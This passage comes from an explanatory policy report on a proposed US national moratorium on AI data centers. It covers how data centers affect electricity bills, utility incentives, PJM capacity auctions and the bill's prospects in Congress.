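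Other companies focused on electricity. On 16 September, the day the House passed that bill, Google, Nvidia and the startup Emerald AI launched a coalition for flexible power, according to *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026). A flexible data center cuts its electricity use when the grid is under strain, for example by delaying non-urgent work or moving it to another site. Utilities have to build enough equipment for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so a data center that uses less power in those hours can connect to the grid with fewer new power plants and lines.

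A promise to reduce demand when asked could help more than a general promise to be a good neighbor, because a utility can measure whether a data center kept it. It works better for training a model, which a company can pause for an hour, than for running a chatbot, whose users expect an answer right away. Some sites might also cut their use of the grid by running diesel generators, which would make the neighbors' air dirtier on the days when the grid was most strained.

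## What did the utilities say, and do data centers raise electricity bills?

No reply to the November call has turned up from the power industry, including the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the association of investor-owned electric utilities. Public power agencies, rural cooperatives, the Virginia utility Dominion or the grid operator PJM may have replied without drawing much notice.

The industry was already worried about the midterms. On the day of the press conference, Wilden (2026) reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the analytics firm Orennia estimated 191 gigawatts of planned data centers faced new risk after the elections, especially in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than the 138 gigawatts of generating capacity that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, bought in its July auction, though developers were probably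 never going to build many of the planned data centers.

The industry's earlier statements don't address a national moratorium directly, but they favor building. On 19 May, EEI's president, Drew Maloney, said that existing ratepayers shouldn't bear the burden of new data centers and that the country needed "more generation and more steel in the ground" (EEI, 2026). On 23 July, he said that connecting data centers responsibly "creates win-wins in our communities." Leaders of several power associations discussed the backlash in October, and Larson (2026), in *Data Centers, Gas, and Who Pays*, summed up their view as "there's no shortcut around building." The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, wrote to the House energy subcommittee about AI and the grid in April, two months before Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill.

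### Why utilities want the demand

Investor-owned utilities profit by investing in plants, lines and substations, and generally make no profit on fuel. Regulators let them charge customers for the cost of these investments plus a return for shareholders. If a utility spends $1 billion, half of it shareholders' money, and regulators allow a 10 percent return on that half, shareholders earn $50 million in the first year. That amount then shrinks as customers pay off the equipment.

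Growing demand gives utilities a reason to build more, but demand had barely grown for two decades. Grid Strategies (2025) calculated that if the industry's forecasts were right, electricity use would rise 5.7 percent a year for five years, or by about a third in total. In June, Howland (2026) reported in *Utility sector outlook deteriorates on affordability concerns* that the ratings agency Fitch expected utilities to spend $240 billion on capital projects in 2026.

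Utilities therefore have a financial reason to say that data centers are good for customers. But they also have a reason to keep bills down, because Fitch warned that political pressure could stop them from recovering their costs on time. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, has a section on utilities' conflicting incentives. City-owned utilities and cooperatives have less to gain from growth because they have no outside shareholders to reward.

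### How a data center can lower or raise bills

Electricity prices have to cover fixed costs, such as power lines, as well as the cost of generating each unit of power. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year, sells 10 million megawatt-hours, and spends $40 generating each one. It has to charge an average of $100 per megawatt-hour, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then a new data center buys another 2 million megawatt-hours a year and requires new equipment costing $60 million a year. Fixed costs rise to $660 million, but the utility spreads them over 12 million megawatt-hours, so the average price falls to $95.

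If the new equipment cost $200 million a year instead, the average price would rise to about $107. At $120 million a year, the average price would stay the same, because the data center would add as much fixed cost per megawatt-hour as existing customers already pay.

Data centers can also raise bills through wholesale markets, where many utilities buy their power. In these markets, every generator typically receives the price of the most expensive plant needed at the time. Suppose existing customers use 10,000 megawatts in one hour, and the last plant needed charges $30 per megawatt-hour, so they pay $300,000. New data centers then add 1,000 megawatts, which requires a plant that charges $40. The data centers pay $40,000, the full price of their own power. But existing customers now pay the $40 rate too, or $400,000 in all, and the extra $100,000 goes to the owners of the other plants.

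In this example, everyone else's power costs a third more even though nobody has subsidized the data centers. High prices should eventually attract new plants, which would bring prices back down. That takes longer now because manufacturers have long waiting lists for gas turbines and transformers.

### What happened before 2025

Until recently, the benefit from sharing fixed costs seems to have been the larger of the two effects in most states. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group found that prices tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and rise in states where it shrank. Outside PJM, costs in recent years had risen mostly because of transmission and distribution, and extra power had been fairly cheap.

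A pattern like this doesn't show that growth lowered prices, because companies may choose to build in states where they expect power to stay cheap. To try to get around this problem, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, needed something that affected where data centers went but had no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, since fiber-optic cables often follow highways, and adjusted for each state's population and economic output.

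Using data from 2015 to 2024, they estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 percent, though their equation implies closer to 2.4 percent for an exact doubling. The estimated effect was half as large when they used only data from 2019 onward.

The result depends heavily on the highway method. When Watten and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, they found almost no effect. Highways could also affect electricity prices in other ways, such as by attracting factories or spreading out suburbs. The lead author works at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities. The study is good evidence that data centers did not raise average household prices much before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them. Virginia supports the more cautious reading, because data centers use over 20 percent of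 the state's electricity and its prices rose by about the national average.

### What changed in PJM

PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and it sets the price by auction. That price applies to nearly all the capacity PJM buys, so a shortage raises the cost for everyone.

The capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after, according to the State of New Jersey (2026). It then rose above $325 for two years, and the latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, cleared at $325. Caps kept the last three prices from going higher. For a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, the annual cost would rise from about $32 at the first price to $356 at the latest, if its supplier bought all its capacity at auction.

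PJM (2026) put the total value of the July auction at $16.4 billion but noted that customers wouldn't pay all of it, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimated how much less the auctions would have cost without data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July total. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. Data centers will pay part of that, but households and other businesses will pay much of it.

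Most of these costs come from data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion in costs in the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so customers can pay more because of forecast demand, even if the data centers open late or are never built.

Forecasts are hard to get right because developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, which London Economics (2025) described as a cheap, low-risk strategy. A forecast that is too high can raise prices. New power plants would lower them, but New Jersey's report said that uncertainty about data center growth, along with possible changes to PJM's rules, had made investors reluctant to build.

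PJM blamed its shortage of capacity on both an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain problems, so data centers are not the only cause. The estimates are still strong evidence that data centers have raised costs in PJM's territory. They do not conflict with the highway study, because its data end in 2024 and customers did not start paying the first of the high prices until June 2025.

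### How well do the public figures hold up?

On 24 June, Pallone cited the PJM costs when he argued for a halt. According to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), he said the region's grid operator had estimated that ratepayers paid over $9 billion "last year" for the electricity data centers need.

The size of the figure is plausible. Subtracting the last two auctions from Bowring's four-auction total leaves $16.6 billion for the first two, so one of them could easily account for $9 billion. But the estimate appears to come from the independent monitor rather than PJM. It would also cover a year from June to May, so customers could not have paid all of it in 2025. And it measures the cost of reserving capacity, not the cost of the electricity itself.

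Pallone also said that electricity prices were 18 percent higher than when Trump took office in January 2025. Berkeley Lab found in its July update that average prices rose 2.6 percent from 2024 to 2025 after inflation, according to Utility Dive (2026). The two figures cover different periods, and Pallone's is probably not adjusted for inflation. Electricity also tends to cost more in summer than in January, so comparing a summer price with a January one would exaggerate the increase. The 18 percent includes increases from every cause, such as more expensive natural gas.

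Food & Water Watch said in a December 2025 letter that electricity rates rose 21.3 percent between 2021 and 2024, "largely" because of data centers. The increase is about right, but the explanation is weak. Watten and colleagues calculated that electricity rates rose 5.2 percent a year in that period while core consumer prices rose 5.8 percent, so electricity did not become more expensive relative to other things. The biggest increases were in the Northeast and on the West Coast, and California's came largely from wildfire costs. PJM's capacity prices since 2025 would be better evidence for the group's case.

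The group's projections of demand are more defensible. Watten and colleagues cite an EPRI forecast that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4.5 percent in 2024. The letter's scenario, in which data centers triple in five years, is within that range. The group later claimed that data centers' energy demand will triple by 2028, which would require growth near the top of the range if measured from 2024.

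EEI overstated its case in the other direction. Its *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (2026) says recent reports show that data centers "are not driving up electric bills," but it also says earlier studies found that customers had largely avoided cost increases "outside the PJM Interconnection region." That large exception includes Pallone's district. EEI's examples of savings also come mostly from other regions. For instance, Georgia's regulators approved a plan to cut customers' rates by about $50 a year, and Iowa's approved a five-year freeze for Alliant Energy's residential customers.

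### What could happen in Texas

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if developers completed all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They found the cheapest mix of new power plants and transmission lines, then calculated wholesale prices and each household's share of the new transmission costs.

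Using weather and demand patterns from 2023, they found that household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour between May and October. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more each month. About two thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission. With patterns from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

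These are model results, not a forecast. Developers will probably cancel many of the projects, the model leaves out winter, and the transmission estimate uses an artificial version of the Texas grid. The calculation also seems to omit what data centers would pay toward existing power lines, the main benefit the utilities cite. But the split between wholesale prices and transmission matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to protect households without a moratorium.

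### What large-load tariffs can do

A tariff is a regulated list of prices and conditions for electricity service. Utilities and state regulators have been writing special tariffs for very large customers, which often require long contracts, deposits, exit fees and minimum bills. Under a minimum bill of 85 percent, for example, a data center that reserved 200 megawatts but used 100 would still pay for 170. EEI calls these arrangements "fair share agreements" and counted 24 states that had adopted them by 23 July, with decisions pending in six more.

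The Ratepayer Protection Act would ask other states to consider similar terms. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

These tariffs protect best against the risk that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. In the earlier example, the utility spent $60 million a year on new equipment and expected the average price to fall to $95. If the data center never opened, the other customers would pay $106. With a minimum bill large enough to cover the equipment, they would keep paying $100. Exit fees and deposits also discourage developers from asking for power they don't need, which should improve forecasts.

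Utilities may not want to be very strict about speculative data center projects, though, because turning away a doubtful customer may also mean losing a chance to invest. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reported that the utility profit model was complicating efforts to weed out such projects. Some costs are also hard to assign. Local grid projects are "fairly easy to trace back to a specific data center," according to Utility Dive's *BAAJA advances to uncertain fate* (2026), but a regional transmission line may serve dozens of towns.

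Tariffs do much less to limit wholesale prices. In the Texas model, data centers paid about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion annual cost of new transmission. If they paid all of it, the increase for households would fall only from 1.64 cents to about 1.12 cents, because the part caused by wholesale prices would remain. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers reduced the increase more, to 0.92 cents.

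Tariffs protect other customers better in states such as Georgia, where the utility owns most of the plants that supply it and regulators set prices based on its costs. A well-written tariff there can charge a data center for the new plants it requires. In PJM's territory and Texas, a data center can pay its full bill and still make power more expensive for everyone else.

This also causes a problem for the Moratorium Act, which requires that data centers built after the halt not raise consumers' utility bills. Pallone set a similar standard in June when he said bills should not rise "by a single cent" because of data centers. In a wholesale market, almost any large new customer raises the price at least slightly in some hours. Unless Congress allowed for savings elsewhere on the bill or required data centers to bring enough new power to offset their effect, no project in those markets could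 meet the condition.

### What would a halt do to bills?

A halt would not cut anyone's bill right away. Existing data centers would keep running, and customers would keep paying for the plants and lines that utilities had already built for those centers. PJM has also set its main capacity prices through May 2029. Smaller follow-up auctions could return some money to customers if demand turned out lower than expected, but most of the capacity costs would remain.

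The savings would come later, mainly from avoided price increases. Nearly all the data center costs in PJM's December auction came from unbuilt projects, so removing such projects from the forecast could lower future prices considerably. Prices might not return to $28.92, because PJM agreed to a minimum price as well as a maximum for one more auction. In Texas, a partial halt might save less than people expect. Zhou and colleagues found that building a quarter of the announced projects would cause about 60 percent of the wholesale price increase expected from building them all.

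Who pays for a half-finished power plant depends on who owns it. In PJM and Texas, independent companies own many of the plants and usually take the loss if demand is lower than expected. If they finished the plants anyway, the extra supply would lower prices for customers. But a regulated utility can usually charge its customers for a plant that regulators approved, even if the data center it was meant for never opens.

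A moratorium could leave utilities with large investments they can't use. Investor-owned utilities and transmission companies planned to invest about $138 billion in the grid from 2026 to 2028, according to EEI figures published in January and reported by S&P Global. Much of that would go ahead anyway, because old lines need replacing and demand is growing for other reasons. But a utility that had already ordered a substation for one data center might have no other use for it. Utility Dive reported that utilities and their ratepayers were vulnerable to such stranded investments even without a ban. Minimum bills might not protect them if a federal law kept the data center from opening, because some contracts excuse the customer from paying in that situation.

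Supporters of a halt can still make a reasonable case on prices. A pause in growth could give utilities and regulators what Electrical Contractor called "some breathing room" to plan without making other customers pay. Watten and colleagues, whose study also helps the case made by EEI's members, wrote that delaying new connections could avoid price increases entirely where equipment shortages are temporary. They said that charging data centers the inflated cost of expansion could do the same.

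That is an argument for delaying projects only where power is scarce, as in much of PJM's territory, and only until the shortage eases. The Moratorium Act would also stop projects where power is plentiful and a new data center could help pay for the grid, and it would not lift the halt when the shortage ends.

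## Could the moratorium become law?

The Moratorium Act is very unlikely to become law before 2029. President Trump would almost certainly veto it, and its supporters are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. In the next Congress, they could still hold hearings, limit what federal agencies do for data centers and push for stricter rules on costs.

### Starting again in January

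Bills that haven't become law expire when a Congress ends, so Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders will have to reintroduce theirs in January and collect cosponsors again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards on 12 November that someone would probably make a similar proposal, but that it was "unclear how much steam it will gain." No news of a hearing or vote on the bill has turned up since the November call.

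The speaker of the House decides which committees receive a bill. This year's moratorium bill went to Energy and Commerce and, presumably because of its export ban, to Foreign Affairs. Neither committee had acted on it by the end of August, according to LegiScan. A second committee gives opponents another place to stall the bill, but the sponsors could avoid this by dropping the export ban.

As chairman of Energy and Commerce, Pallone could schedule a hearing or a committee vote, but he would need a majority of the members to approve the bill. Castor's opposition shows he can't count on every Democrat. Pallone told Siegel in July that he was trying to get information "before we move ahead with any specific legislation." Siegel noted that pursuing a policy most of the party doesn't support could be a problem for a committee leader.

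McGovern is in line to chair the Rules Committee, which can send the House a bill that another committee has not approved. But the speaker picks the committee's majority members and expects them to follow the leadership's plans, so McGovern's position would help most after Jeffries had agreed to a vote. McGovern seems to agree, since in September he asked the leadership to let members vote on the moratorium and did not say he would arrange a vote himself.

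Members can bypass the speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign it. But if that many were willing to defy their leaders publicly over a moratorium, the leaders would probably have scheduled a vote already.

The Senate majority leader, who will probably be Schumer, can bring a bill to the floor without waiting for a committee, but he would need 60 votes to end debate on it.

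### The votes

The House bill gained five cosponsors over the summer, which brought the total to 14, all Democrats. The new ones were LaMonica McIver of New Jersey, Maxine Waters and Mark DeSaulnier of California, Shomari Figures of Alabama and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland. More may have signed on since then.

Adding Ocasio-Cortez, Pallone, Pingree and the two members-elect who spoke on 17 November brings the total to 19 supporters of a national halt, if all of them serve in the next Congress. A majority of the full House is 218, so they would need another 199 votes. The count of 19 is a minimum, because some Democrats would no doubt vote for a halt without cosponsoring the bill, and many of the party's candidates promised some kind of pause.

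No final seat counts for the midterms were found, so it isn't possible to say exactly how many Democrats could defect without defeating a moratorium. As a rough guide, 46 House Democrats voted for the permitting bill. If the same number opposed a moratorium next year, Democrats would need 264 seats to pass it without Republican votes. Some of those 46 are leaving Congress, though, and their successors may think differently.

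A moratorium would be harder to pass in the Senate. Democrats need at least 51 seats to control it because Vice President Vance can break ties. With 51, they would need nine Republicans to end debate, or ten if Fetterman voted no. Hawley is the only Republican senator known to have called for a national moratorium (Bolt, *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium*, 13 November 2026).

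The Ratepayer Protection Act won 57 votes in September, short of the 60 it needed, and went no further. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the permitting bill cleared that threshold on 9 November, by 73 votes to 25. Both bills were far milder than a moratorium, and the permitting bill was meant to help companies build.

A Democratic Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule, but the bill would then go to Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 250 House seats and 51 Senate seats, a united Democratic Party would need the votes of 40 Republican representatives and 16 Republican senators.

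Trump has not indicated that he would sign a moratorium. On 3 December he signed the permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that he promised the country would be building "at record levels at record pace." His term ends on 20 January 2029, about two weeks after the next Congress does, so any moratorium that Congress passes would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

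### Would stopped projects be owed money?

We found no published argument by a lawyer or legal scholar that the Moratorium Act would be unlawful. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, which data centers serve, so a challenge to the ban as a whole would probably fail.

The owners of half-finished projects could make a stronger claim for compensation. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government has to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a rule that stops an owner from using land can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts have to look at the facts of each case, including how much the owner lost and whether the owner had reasonably relied on being able to build.

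A company that had bought land, obtained its permits and poured concrete would have a stronger case under this test than one that had only drawn up plans. The Act's lack of an end date might help owners too, because the Court said that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." If the owners won, the halt could continue, but taxpayers would have to compensate them. Letting builders finish projects already under way would remove most of this risk, though it would delay the effect of the halt.

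### What supporters could gain without passing it

A recorded vote would show where every member stood. After the midterms, Sanders wrote that most Americans want a moratorium and that Democrats "must deliver," according to Newsweek. An October poll by Heatmap News found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Many members would not want to explain to those people why they voted against a halt. But someone who doesn't want a data center nearby may be content with one elsewhere, and a heavy defeat would make the moratorium look weaker than it does now.

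Hearings are much easier to get, because Pallone could hold them whatever Jeffries thought of the bill. Committee chairmen can usually issue subpoenas too, so from January Pallone could try to compel SpaceXAI to hand over the records he requested in July. Those records would give the public some of the information on energy, water and emissions that the Moratorium Act would require companies to report.

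Spending bills could stop some federal help for data centers. Congress often forbids agencies to spend money on particular activities, usually for a year at a time. Pingree, who will likely chair the subcommittee for the Interior Department's budget, could propose that Interior spend nothing on approving data centers on public land. The same bill funds the Environmental Protection Agency, so it could also block money for the agency's proposal, which Siegel described in July, to let companies start building data centers before they have permits.

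A spending bill with these conditions would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. But the two parties have to agree on spending bills to keep the government open, so Democrats could trade for a condition that would never pass on its own. The conditions would have limited effect, though, because most data centers are on private land and need little from the Interior Department.

The moratorium could also be attached to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, the House Armed Services Committee rejected data center amendments to this year's bill (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). Democrats will have a majority on the committee next year, but its leaders tend to resist additions that could endanger the bill.

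Supporters also hope the threat of a halt will make the industry accept stricter rules. Pallone said in July that this was his plan. The federal threat is weak because companies know that Trump's veto will probably keep Congress from imposing a halt before 2029. The threat from states and towns is much more believable. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, in the first half of 2026. At least 17 of the local measures that passed in November were total bans, and several places will hold special elections on similar measures by early 2027.

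Some companies are already making concessions. Amazon, for example, has stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about planned projects. Faced with different restrictions in dozens of states, the industry might welcome a strict federal law, but it would probably want that law to override state and local bans. That would be a bad trade for many of the people now fighting data centers.

### A pause with an end date

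A national pause of a year or two would answer some objections to the Moratorium Act, because it would give China less time to catch up and weaken owners' claims for compensation. The AI Now Institute supports a time-limited halt, but no bill in Congress appears to propose a national pause with a fixed end date.

The moratorium has potential supporters in both parties, though most have endorsed something narrower. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium in August. Richard Blumenthal has worked with Hawley on data center legislation but has not publicly called for a total halt. Matt Hasan, an economist who advises on AI strategy, told Newsweek on 13 November that demanding accountability and being prepared to halt construction nationally "are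 not the same," and the Senate votes so far support that view.

Even some Republicans who sympathize with opponents of data centers reject a national pause. Katie Britt of Alabama said in September that the country needed neither a national moratorium nor "a data center on every corner," according to Semafor's *Britt*. She wanted Congress to write Trump's pledge on electricity costs into law.

A national moratorium could instead follow Warnock's proposal for Georgia, under which the state would lift the halt for individual projects that did not raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution, or rely on secret agreements and special deals. Developers could then start building once they met the conditions, whereas under the Moratorium Act even the most careful developer would have to wait for Congress to pass laws on AI. This version would also be closer to the terms Pallone set in June.

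A measure short of a full halt would probably win more Democratic votes, and perhaps a few Republican ones. But Trump, who objected even to Texas's brief pause, would probably veto a national pause.

### Rules on costs

Rules on costs have by far the best chance of passing, because Congress has just passed some in the permitting law. Edwards wrote on 20 November that utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. Schumer, Heinrich, Whitehouse and nearly every Senate Republican supported the law.

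Food & Water Watch, one of the groups behind the November call, was part of a coalition that asked congressional leaders in October to reject a permitting bill, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). Most House Democrats voted against the bill, but it passed.

The law makes a moratorium harder to achieve. It gives undecided members a reason to wait and see whether the new rules hold bills down. It also makes it harder for a president to withdraw permits, Blum reported, so a future president would have less power to stop construction without Congress. Congress could still override the law by passing a moratorium.

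The rules could take a while. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, began work on its own data center rules in June, Pallone said it would take "months, if not years," according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. Liu and colleagues noted that the details of the new law's cost rules remain unclear. As chairman, Pallone could question FERC's commissioners about their progress and press for a strict reading of the law.

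Democrats could try to tax data centers or end federal tax breaks for them. The Senate can pass such budget measures with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. Reconciliation would almost certainly not work for a construction ban, because it excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Trump could veto a tax as well as a ban.

The GRID Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to keep large new data centers off the grid, may be the closest thing to a halt that could become law while Trump is president. Trump demanded something similar in October. But he also wanted data centers to share their surplus power, which would be difficult without a grid connection.
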